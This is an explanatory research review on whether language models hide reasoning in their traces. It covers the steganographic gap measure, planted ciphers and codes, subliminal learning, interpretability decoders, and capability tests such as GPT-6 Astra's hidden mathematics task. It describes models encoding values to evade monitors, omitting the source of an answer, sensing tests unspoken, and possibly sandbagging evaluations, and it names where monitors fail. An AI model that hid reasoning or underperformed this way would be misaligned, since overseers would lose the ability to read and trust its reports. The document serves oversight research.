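Shannon's measure counts everything a text reveals in principle, even if the reader can't extract it. A letter in French contains as much Shannon information as its English translation, but it's useless to someone who reads only English. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, counts only what a given class of readers can extract.

Anwar and colleagues adapted this idea to let an experimenter choose what counts as success. Let X be a question, Y the correct answer, Z the trace, and V a class of readers, such as everything a particular model can do with suitable prompting. Write U_V(Y|X) for the best average score that any reader in V can reach from the question alone, and U_V(Y|X,Z) for the best score with the trace as well. The usable information in the trace is the gain:

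$$I_V(Z \to Y \mid X) \;=\; U_V(Y \mid X, Z) \;-\; U_V(Y \mid X).$$

If the score is accuracy, the gain is measured in percentage points. It can't be negative, because a reader can ignore the trace. Unlike Shannon information, the gain can grow when somebody processes the text. A paraphraser that sees only the prompt and the trace can't add Shannon information about the model's choice of warehouse, but it can make the existing information usable, as a translator does with the French letter.

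### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap compares the gains of two classes of readers. Anwar and colleagues call the model that can decode the trace the Receiver and the other model the Sentinel. When a model reasons for its own benefit, the Receiver is also the writer, so the two readers are simply the writer and an outsider. The gap and its normalised form are

$$\Delta \;=\; I_{\text{writer}} - I_{\text{outsider}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} \;=\; 1 - \frac{I_{\text{outsider}}}{I_{\text{writer}}}.$$

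If the trace helps the writer, a normalised gap of 0 means the outsider gains just as much from it, and a gap of 1 means the outsider gains nothing.

In the warehouse example, suppose neither model can work through thousands of orders at once, so each names the right site 25% of the time from the request alone. With trace B, the writer reads the region and the list style and is always right, a gain of 75 points. The outsider reads only the region and is right half the time, a gain of 25 points. The gap is 50 points, or 0.67 after normalising. With trace A, both models reach 50%, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero with trace U if the outsider can work out coast or inland from the orders as well as the writer can, because neither model needs the list style.

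The size of the gap depends on how much the hidden content matters for the question, not on how many bits are hidden, so a single bit hidden in the choice of list style can produce a large gap.

The older theory of steganography is a special case of this method. Suppose half of a set of letters contain a hidden message, and the task is to tell which ones do. The writer can always tell, and so gains 50 percentage points over guessing. The best possible outsider gains 50 points multiplied by the total variation distance between the distributions of innocent and coded letters. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The normalised gap is 1 minus the distance, so a perfectly secure code gives a gap of 1. For other questions, the method doesn't require a collection of innocent traces, which avoids the circular search for one.

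### Coins, suns and moons

To test the measure on models whose codes they knew, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to track a coin through up to eight flips. One wrote its reasoning plainly, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could use "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The writer and the outsider then read the same trace and had to name the coin's final side without further reasoning.

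When the model with four codewords was the writer and the model with two was the outsider, the gains were 0.52 and 0.37, so the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52, or about 0.29. The other pairings gave a wide range:

| Writer's codewords | Outsider's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun/East and Moon/West | none | 0.92 |
| Sun/East and Moon/West | Sun and Moon | 0.29 |
| Sun and Moon | none | 0.70 |
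| Any of the three versions | same as the writer's | about 0 |

In the second and third rows, the outsider sees two unfamiliar codewords, but the gaps are very different. The outsider familiar with "Sun" and "Moon" can still read parts of the four-word trace, and probably also expects words like these to stand for sides of a coin. Counting unfamiliar words is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the outsider can do.

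The gain of 0.52 is slightly more than the definition allows. A reader who always names the more common side will be right at least half the time, so the best reader can't gain more than 0.50 from a trace. The writer must have done worse than a coin toss without a trace, so its measured baseline is too low. The error is small, but it shows that the experiment measures how well a model does with a particular prompt, which can be worse than the best it could do.

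An attentive person would soon work out the code in these traces, and models also did better with more time to reason. The researchers gave two ordinary Qwen models traces with "Sun" and "Moon", and kept them reasoning by adding the word "Wait" until they had used a set number of tokens. As that number increased, the gap shrank, and the outsiders more often worked out explicitly that "Sun" meant heads. Measuring the gap with outsiders that must answer immediately can therefore overstate how well a code would evade a monitor that has time to reason.

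The gap can also serve as a training target. An ordinary paraphraser can close it by destroying the hidden content, but then a monitor can't learn what the content was. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a paraphraser for reducing the gap and penalised it when the writer no longer answered correctly after reading the new version. The paraphraser could still do well on both by making the content clear to the outsider. The outsider's gain rose substantially, the writer's gain held up, and the gap almost disappeared. A second paraphraser, trained the same way but without the reward for closing the gap, didn't achieve this.

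This is a promising way to turn a code into evidence, but the paraphraser had the help of instructions warning that the traces might contain codewords. It also trained on only one code with one outsider. The reward depended only on whether the readers answered correctly, so a paraphraser could earn it by stating the right answer clearly while misrepresenting how the writer reached it.

### A cue that anyone can read

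A model can leave its reason out of a text while giving every reader a strong clue to its decision. Anwar and colleagues tested such a case by adapting a loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The task was much like the one Anwar's group used for its planted codes, but a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the summary and then made the decision from it. Lenders in the training data always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. The finances again predicted the decision only about 70% of the time, so conveying nationality in the summary would help the model predict the decision. Training penalised the model for mentioning nationality openly.

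Farquhar and colleagues had seen a model discover a way around this by itself, but the smaller Qwen model didn't. So for the first 1,000 training steps, the researchers rewarded it for using a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, with another model judging the tone. They then trained it on the loan task for 2,000 more steps. It reached about 90% accuracy, well above what the finances alone allowed, which shows that the tone of the summaries carried useful information.

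The outsider was the same model before any of this training. When asked for the loan decision, the writer and the outsider both reached 88% accuracy with the summary. The summary raised the writer's accuracy by 11 points, from 77%, and the normalised gap of −1.00 means that it raised the outsider's by about 22, from about 66%. The outsider gained more because it started lower, not because it read the summary better. The writer had no private advantage either, since a gloomy summary suggests rejection to any capable reader.

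Comparing readers separates an unstated but public cue from a code. The summary would fail the hint test because it never mentions nationality, and a paraphrase that kept the tone would leave the cue in place. The comparison shows that the outsider knows as much as the writer about how to read the summary. The summary therefore belongs with the slanted descriptions that *NEST* calls dog-whistling, rather than with encoded reasoning.

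A summary can conceal something important even when any reader can pick up its cues. The researchers also removed nationality from the application and asked both models to infer it from the summary. The writer was right 44% of the time and the outsider 46%, and neither gained anything from the summary. But anyone who knew that the lender accepted Welsh applicants and rejected English ones could have inferred nationality from the tone almost as often as they could predict the decision. A monitor in the outsider's position would correctly expect a rejection without discovering that it was discriminatory. A gap of zero between writer and outsider rules out a private advantage on the question asked, but it doesn't show that the text gives the real reason.

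The result also applies only to that stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues reported that their model first used tone in this public way, but after many more training steps it switched to a private scheme that did give it an advantage over an untrained auditor. Anwar and colleagues couldn't check this in their model because longer training was unstable.

### Choosing the outsider

The outsider needs to match the writer in everything except knowledge of the code. If the outsider is weaker, the gap can be positive even when there is no code. Suppose the writer of trace U can immediately work out coast or inland from the orders, but the outsider can't. By supplying the region, the trace raises the writer's accuracy from 50% to 100% and the outsider's from 25% to 50%. The normalised gap is 0.5, although neither model has got any information from the list style.

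A weaker outsider can also make the gap too small. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues shifted the letters of some words in ordinary traces thirteen places along the alphabet before the outsider saw them. With a small outsider and few shifted words, the gap was negative. The outsider had more to gain from any help, and this outweighed what it lost by being unable to read the shifted words.

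The outsider must attempt the task as well as be capable of it. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to plan secret flaws in computer programs using a cipher that replaced pairs of letters, then asked several models to recover the input that would trigger each flaw. After 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with the original GPT-4.1 as the outsider and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when it saw the ciphered text, perhaps because of its safety training, so its gap reflects these refusals more than the difficulty of the cipher.

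The six codes that Anwar and colleagues planted in loan summaries show how much the result depends on this choice. Their outsider was the model they had trained on ordinary summaries, which they compared with the models that knew the codes. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six codes. The comparison also detected the code that neither paraphraser could remove, in which the model gave a favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts. With that code, the outsider was right 72% of the time and the writer 100%.

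That looks inconsistent with the tone experiment, since an unfavourable description went with rejection in both cases. The outsider's training probably explains the difference. A model that has learned to judge ordinary summaries by their finances is likely to make little use of tone, whereas the untrained outsider in the earlier experiment picked it up. Whether a cue like this looks private can therefore depend on how the outsider was trained.

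The largest of the six gaps was partly an artefact of the same kind. The summaries that used capital or lower-case headings as a code were long and analytical, unlike the short lists the outsider had trained on. The outsider accepted almost everyone when given these summaries and was right only 48% of the time. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

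Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the most capable ones. This is harder when the text comes from a developer's strongest model, because there may be no equally capable outsider. A copy of the model would be equally capable, but it would also be able to decode the text.

### Questions that miss the code

Outsiders can sometimes answer one question from a trace but not another. When the researchers shifted the letters of every word in mathematics traces along the alphabet, the digits stayed the same, so outsiders could still find most answers from the numbers, and the gap never exceeded 0.15. The same shift hid sentences that the researchers had planted, such as "I am in evaluation mode", and the gap rose sharply when they asked whether a trace contained such a sentence.

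Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, a model could in principle produce a trace with no gap on any of them but a positive gap on some other question. Adding questions can reduce what a model could hide but can't eliminate it, so the practical response is to ask about the specific harms that worry the auditor.

A test can also miss a code if it leaves out information the writer would have in real use. Suppose the list style in a warehouse trace records whether the choice of coast or inland matches a second bit, such as whether the date is odd or even. If the test doesn't show the date, even the writer can't learn anything about the site from the list style, so an auditor could test the trace many times without finding a gap. In real use, the writer would see the date, combine it with the list style and recover the site exactly.

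The method also misses a message that the model will use only weeks later, because it measures what a reader does with the trace during the test. A model that suspects a test could answer badly on purpose, which would shrink its apparent gain. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do well, because ignoring the trace completely would look suspicious and the model wouldn't know how well the outsider had done. This offers some protection, but it depends on keeping the outsider's ability secret.

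### Information that no reasoning uses

The gap also stays at zero when the hidden information is irrelevant to the question, as with a watermark that identifies the company behind a text. Subliminal learning is another example. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate number sequences, and filtered out explicit references to the animal. A student model trained on the numbers acquired the same preference.

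Their explanation relied on the two models starting from the same weights, and they saw no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps transfer a great deal but isn't necessary. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When the teacher and student were copies of the same small Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the median rise in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

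Much of the signal can be crude. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number opened the teacher's sequences, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. This removed any message in the order of the numbers and any connection to the prompt. In the Pythia family of models, students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but in the OLMo family they acquired only 5–36%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of a teacher with a favourite colour often became more likely to name either that colour or a related one. An encoded intermediate result would need to be more exact than these signals.

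The numbers carry information about the teacher that an ordinary reader can't see, but there is no reason to think that the teacher uses them to reason. The student's preference changes because training on the numbers adjusts its weights, not because it decodes them as it reads. Finding model-specific information in a text is therefore not enough to show that the text contains encoded reasoning.

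Subliminal learning also complicates the paraphrase test that trains new models on traces. Roger trained copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and traits transfer most strongly between models this closely related. If the copy trained on original traces had done better than the one trained on paraphrases, it might have picked up a useful trait from the statistics of the text, even if the traces didn't encode any intermediate results. Comparing readers avoids this problem as long as the experimenter doesn't train either reader on the suspect traces.

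### Reading words from the middle of the network

None of these tests involves looking inside the model. Researchers with access to its internal numbers, called activations, can look for an intermediate result directly, whether or not it appears in the text.

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally converts its internal numbers into word probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model had to stop there and produce a token. If h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final numbers into scores for each token, then

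$$p_\ell \;=\; \text{softmax}\big(W \cdot \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token at a middle layer is often a word related to what the model is working on.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, used the lens on a model that reasoned in a cipher. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to shift every letter of its reasoning thirteen places in the alphabet while answering in normal English. They asked it 50 multi-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California, and it usually wrote both correctly in cipher.

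At the middle and later layers, the lens often showed the English word the model was about to write in cipher. It worked best around layer 58. The researchers took the most likely word at each position, removed repetitions, and had a small model turn the result into a readable paragraph. A larger model graded these reconstructions against the true reasoning. Keeping only the words with high scores improved the grades substantially. None of the steps required knowledge of the cipher.

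A monitor would have noticed this cipher at once, so the experiment tests the decoding of ciphered reasoning rather than of encoded reasoning. The cipher was also a favourable case because the training data was the original model's own English reasoning with the letters shifted. It was probably easiest for the model to learn to keep reasoning in English internally and convert each word at the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a scheme that developed during reinforcement learning might correspond less neatly to English.

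### Decoding the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the same lens on filler tokens, which contain no readable information about the intermediate results. One of their tasks was to add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The lens showed the first number early in the row of dots and the second number later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, which located the failure at the addition step in those cases.

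To find values like these without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every dot, across the layers in the second half of the network. They subtracted the average result across many questions, which removed tokens that always scored highly. They then added up the scores across positions and gave the top 50 tokens to a judge, another model that had to infer what the first model had been computing without being shown the question. The best judge recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases.

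The higher figures include some guessing by the judge. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge's accuracy on the addition task fell from 82% to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90% to 28% for Kimi K2. The remaining successes presumably came from other words in the list, such as the names of the elements. But the figures without a judge can't have come from this kind of guessing. The researchers also recovered the key value about 82% of the time on equations whose meaningless variable names gave nothing to guess from.

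Finding a value inside a model doesn't prove the model uses it, so the researchers repeated their copying experiment on selected dots. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens often showed the first number raised the answer to the question they had copied from almost as far up the model's ranking as copying the whole row did. Copying the other 41 positions had much less effect. The values the lens found were therefore at the same positions as the information the model relied on.

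They also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. With written steps, each value appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it down. With dots as filler, the values were spread across the row. A monitor can use the pattern from written steps as a baseline for ordinary reasoning. If an important value appears internally and the text that follows is about something else, the trace isn't recording that step in the usual way.

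The lens can find a number or a city, but it may miss a goal or an intention that no single word expresses. It also misses anything stored in directions that the conversion to words ignores. The experiments didn't test it on models that were trying to evade it. Using the lens requires access to a model's full internal numbers, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

### Turning internal states into sentences

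Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the internal numbers from a single token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards the pair for reducing the average error

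$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2,$$

where h is the original list of numbers, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction. The trained pairs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the internal numbers, so the descriptions still missed a good deal.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that answer. A separate technique for tracing influences inside the network supported this account. Claude's reply left out the source of its answer, which the researchers could recover only by examining the model's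 internal states.

The best-known result concerns models that suspect a test without saying so. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its trace never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its internal states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced it. It also reports them on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary use of Claude.

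Nobody can check a model's suspicions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's internal numbers towards a state associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed level on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were within the noise. The descriptions therefore probably track something real, but the percentages can't be taken literally, because the researchers flagged a transcript if a description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed suspicion. On the blackmail test as a whole, this sampling found suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, so failing to find suspicion is weak evidence that there was none.

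The descriptions also contain mistakes. While Claude was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that didn't appear in the text. A person can catch errors about the text by checking it, but can't check statements about the model's reasoning in the same way. The descriptions were more often right about general themes than about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other methods.

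The descriptions are also text that one model writes for another to use. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the verbaliser could learn to hide data in its wording. In early runs, which didn't start by training both copies on readable summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. For the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly less accurate, and the drop in accuracy didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relied mainly on the meaning, although codes that survive paraphrasing could survive these changes too.

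### Telling omission from encoding on the inside

Finding a value inside the model doesn't settle whether its trace omits or encodes it. In the warehouse example, the internal states should show "coast" or "inland" at some point with all three traces, since the model has to settle on a site in every case. The differences appear when the experimenter also tests the text:

| | Trace A (omission) | Trace B (encoding) | Trace U (unused) |
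|---|---|---|---|
| Coast or inland appears in the internal states | yes | yes | yes |
| A reader who knows the rule can recover it from the text | no | yes | yes |
| Internal states after the list, once somebody swaps the list style | same site | other site | same site |

In omission, a value appears inside the model but nobody can recover it from the text, even with the model's help. For encoding, the value inside the model has to change when the text's surface form changes and its meaning stays the same. The swap would be easier to interpret if the experimenter also removed the orders from the prompt before the model read the trace. The list would then be the only remaining source for coast or inland, so if the value still appeared and changed with the list's style, it would have to come from the list.

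Brauer and colleagues came closest to demonstrating the first pattern. The dots looked the same for every question, so they couldn't have encoded the values, and the copying experiments showed that the model used its internal states. The evidence on unspoken suspicion is less complete. The researchers found suspicion in the model's internal states but none stated in the trace. They didn't test whether a reader who knew what to look for could detect it from the wording, or how much it affected the model's choices.

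None of these experiments tested the second pattern in a readable reasoning trace. Fang and Marks decoded text that was visibly ciphered, and the checks on natural language autoencoders reworded the descriptions rather than a model's reasoning. The models with planted loan codes would be a good place to start, because the researchers already know each rule. They could look for the applicant's nationality, or the decision it leads to, in the internal states of the model reading the summary. They could then switch the headings from capitals to lower case and check whether the result changes.

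## How well current models can reason in hidden form

How to interpret a doubtful test result depends on how likely encoding was before the test. An odd list style in a model's trace is probably a harmless habit if the model can't run a calculation through ordinary-looking text, but it deserves a closer look if the model can. In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues measured this ability by trying to teach it to models.

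### Three skills compared

The tests paired ordinary requests with hidden tasks that produced a series of values, and compared three skills. For hidden messages, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to conceal them in its answer. The ciphered reasoning tests left out the ordinary request, and the model worked out the values itself and wrote them as openly meaningless words. Encoded reasoning combined the two skills, so the model had to work out each value and record it in the formatting of a normal-looking answer.

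The models did this in their answers, with their reasoning traces switched off. Many models are bad at following instructions about their traces, so a failure there might have shown only that the model couldn't control what it wrote in its trace. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for signs of content that didn't serve the request. An answer counted as covert if it scored 3 or less.

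The researchers first tried prompting alone. They gave eight models a description of a code and two worked examples, then asked them to record ten values. Several combinations of model and code were both accurate and covert for hidden messages, but essentially none were for encoded reasoning. In the shell game with five cups, no model did better with encoded reasoning than with no trace, although GPT-5.5 did do better with ciphered reasoning. Giving GPT-5.5 more examples didn't help it encode its reasoning. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues had reported a small gain from encoded reasoning, but Schulz and colleagues repeated that experiment and concluded that the gain probably had another cause.

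They then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with reinforcement learning. The ordinary request was a short mathematics question, and the hidden task was five keep-or-flip steps. Training rewarded correctly recorded values and reduced the reward for suspicious answers. The model learned ciphered reasoning almost at once and hidden messages in about 100 training steps. Its encoded reasoning was still stuck at 69% of values correct after 760 training steps, and letting the model invent its own code didn't help.

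### Why the first few values were right

In the failed runs, the Qwen model recorded the first value correctly but was close to chance from the third value on. Two correct values followed by three 50% guesses would average 70%, almost exactly its score. The prompted models showed the same pattern over ten values.

A model that read its earlier values back from the text would have only one small step each time. To get the eighth value, it would read the seventh and keep or flip it, which is no harder than getting the second from the first. A model that works everything out inside its forward passes must handle a longer and longer sequence, so it should do well at first and then fail. The failed runs followed this second pattern, so the models were apparently only hiding values they already had.

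In the hidden-message tests, accuracy stayed near 100% from the first value to the last when the prompt supplied the values. This rules out the simpler explanation that the models lost their place in the code.

### Training on finished examples

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model produces, so these failures could mean that the model never tried the method. An earlier project, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, got a small Qwen model to encode steps that it needed in a simple task, but most attempts stalled because the model either didn't find this behaviour or learned to exploit the monitor instead.

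Schulz and colleagues avoided the problem with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate finished examples. A program had already placed the correct values in these examples. The table gives the number of training steps that six open models needed to record 95% of values correctly:

| Model | Running sum, hidden messages | Running sum, encoded reasoning | Shell game, hidden messages | Shell game, encoded reasoning |
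|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Ciphered reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Encoded reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations, and in those six it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as hidden messages did.

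Two of the five failures are weak evidence. The researchers stopped Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game, after twice as many steps as hidden messages had taken. All six successful runs needed more steps than that, so they would also have looked like failures if stopped then. The other three failures are stronger evidence because those runs continued for about ten times as long as hidden messages had taken.

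There is no clear pattern in which models succeeded. gpt-oss-120B learned the shell game but not the running sum, although the shell game is harder in theory. The two tasks also used different codes, so the results can't show whether the task or the code caused the difference.

### A task full of arbitrary choices

Encoded reasoning was much easier when the researchers made an ordinary request for a method that solves a knapsack problem by trying many random packings and keeping the best. In a knapsack problem, the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Nobody expects a reason for any particular packing, so a model can encode hidden values in its choice of packings without making the answer look odd.

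GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could reason in hidden form from a prompt with a few examples. It had to follow 24 instructions to either keep or flip a value, and it recorded the right value at every position. Its final answer was correct 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately, which is no better than chance.

Reinforcement learning also worked on a nine-step task. The Qwen model that had been stuck at 69% with mathematics questions recorded every value correctly within about 20 training steps, and its answers became less suspicious as training went on.

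That run rewarded each correctly recorded value, which ordinary training is unlikely to do, so the researchers tried again, rewarding only the final answer. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, but a related model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by step 30. Its recorded values also became accurate, though the reward did not depend on them.

This is the most worrying result in the study, because developers often reward only final answers. But the prompt had described the code, so the model only had to discover that using it helped. The result doesn't show that a model would invent a code under the same reward.

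### Did the models use what they had recorded?

The researchers corrupted one recorded value to check whether the model relied on its own text. In a keep-or-flip task, a model that relies on its text will then get every later value reversed.

None of the successful trained models returned to the correct values after an error that came later than the first three or four positions. The models trained on knapsack problems by reinforcement learning carried the error forward, as did Qwen and Inkling-Small after supervised training. Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B produced values that matched neither the true sequence nor the altered one. Some models recovered from errors in the first few positions, which is also about as far as the failed runs got.

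The carried errors are strong evidence that those models were reading their own text. The evidence is weaker for Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B, since the alteration may have confused them. Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive. They point out that an altered text is unlike what the model would write on its own, so the test shows only which one the model follows when the text and its internal calculation disagree.

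### Four jobs in one forward pass

Models learned to hide values and to calculate in an illegible format, yet they struggled to do both together. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the combination puts too much work into a single forward pass:

| | Read back the previous value | Work out the next one | Record it | Continue the ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | no | no | yes | yes |
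| Ciphered reasoning | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Encoded reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Encoded reasoning in arbitrary choices | yes | yes | yes | hardly any work |

The last row would explain the knapsack results. The ordinary task does not limit which packings the model tries, so at the positions that carry hidden values, the model's job is much the same as in ciphered reasoning.

The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, because their experiments weren't designed to test it. One test would be to give the model the ordinary text word for word, so that it only had to choose the formatting. If the hypothesis is right, encoded reasoning should then become almost as easy as ciphered reasoning.

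The idea also suggests that a monitor should look at the many choices nobody expects an agent to justify when it writes software, such as variable names. Schulz and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to these. An essay can also be worded in many ways, but each word has to fit the argument, so the model has more to do in the same pass.

### How far the results extend

Schulz and colleagues present their results as an estimate of the most that models can learn, not of how often encoding would arise in deployment. Their hidden tasks were much simpler than planning an escape from a developer's control. The researchers also told the models what to do, and most of the training gave feedback on every value.

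The researchers acknowledge that the estimate could be too low, for example if somebody finds a code that works in any text and is as easy to learn as the one for knapsack problems. They consider this unlikely, partly because models that designed their own codes did no better.

The choice of models is a more serious problem. The researchers applied their strongest methods only to small and mid-sized models, and tested frontier models only by prompting. Within each method, the more capable model tended to be the one that succeeded. The results are therefore little evidence of what a frontier model could learn from the same training, and Schulz and colleagues ask the leading developers to run that experiment.

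### Worse than filler

Karpov tested five Claude and GPT models using only prompts. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as one about remote work, while secretly solving an arithmetic problem, an equation or a maze. Karpov chose problems that each model could usually solve with written reasoning but not without it.

An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a monitor detected nothing, and the same model failed the same problem both when it answered at once and when it first wrote 400 dots. The success rate did not exceed 11% in any of the 18 combinations of model and task, and it was zero in most of them.

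Success is rare partly because the last condition excludes any problem that a model can solve with dots. Comparing the two methods directly avoids this problem. Karpov counted the problems that each model solved covertly but not with dots, and those it solved with dots but not covertly. The counts were 0 and 128 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 11 and 14 for GPT-5.4-mini. The second count was higher for all five models.

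An ordinary answer also gives a model extra forward passes, so a model that ignored the code might have done about as well as with dots. The much poorer results suggest that trying to encode interfered with the calculation, which fits the idea that the model had too much to do in one pass. But Karpov also counted attempts as failures when models refused the instruction or reasoned openly, so the figures reflect willingness as well as ability.

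Hiding a known sequence was easier. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits without error, though its accuracy fell sharply with longer sequences and longer numbers. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. The training experiments show that models can get better at hiding messages without learning to reason in encoded form.

### A hidden mathematics problem

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra, a more recent model, had to complete a software task, secretly solve a mathematics problem and hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need to write out its reasoning.

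Neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve the problems without being detected. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it usually solved when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to both its trace and its actions detected it every time.

OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning that it would normally need to write down. The test supports this for long calculations. But OpenAI told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a real monitor may not know the subject of the hidden reasoning. The test also relied on prompting, and Schulz and colleagues found that training can produce encoded reasoning where prompting fails.

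Astra also depends less than Sol on written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that without a reasoning trace, Astra can solve half of the competition problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the estimate was half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

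### Controlling a trace on request

Controllability is a model's ability to shape its trace on request. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measured it in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), a study in collaboration with OpenAI. They paired questions from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the trace, such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with such instructions only 5% of the time. Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (2026).

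Those scores soon went out of date. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The AI Security Institute measured higher scores in its own test, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, and also found that control weakens over longer stretches of reasoning.

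In one example of the change, the models were told to alternate capital and lower-case letters throughout their reasoning trace while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey, then broke the rule. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose. Astra wrote the whole calculation in alternating letters, starting from the first word. All three got the right answer.

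### Why control is not encoding

Astra's alternating letters are strange to look at, but they hide nothing. The calculation is there for anyone to read, and the capitals follow a fixed pattern whatever its results are. The information formula makes the same point. The surface part can't be larger than the uncertainty about the surface form itself:

$$I(C;\,S \mid X, M) \;\le\; H(S \mid X, M).$$

If an instruction in the prompt completely determines which letters are capitalized, the capitals add no uncertainty and can't carry an intermediate result. Encoding a result requires a surface form that changes with it.

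In another example, the trace omitted the model's reasoning, although the case looks more like hidden reasoning. OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else in their traces. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. The question needs only a recalled name, which a model can retrieve inside its forward passes, and nothing suggests that the desk or the mug encoded any reasoning.

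A model that encodes reasoning in its trace on request must be able to control the trace and calculate through the controlled text. Astra has improved greatly at controlling its trace, but the mathematics test found no sign of calculation through controlled text. A low controllability score doesn't rule out encoding, because training could teach the model a code that it can't produce on request.

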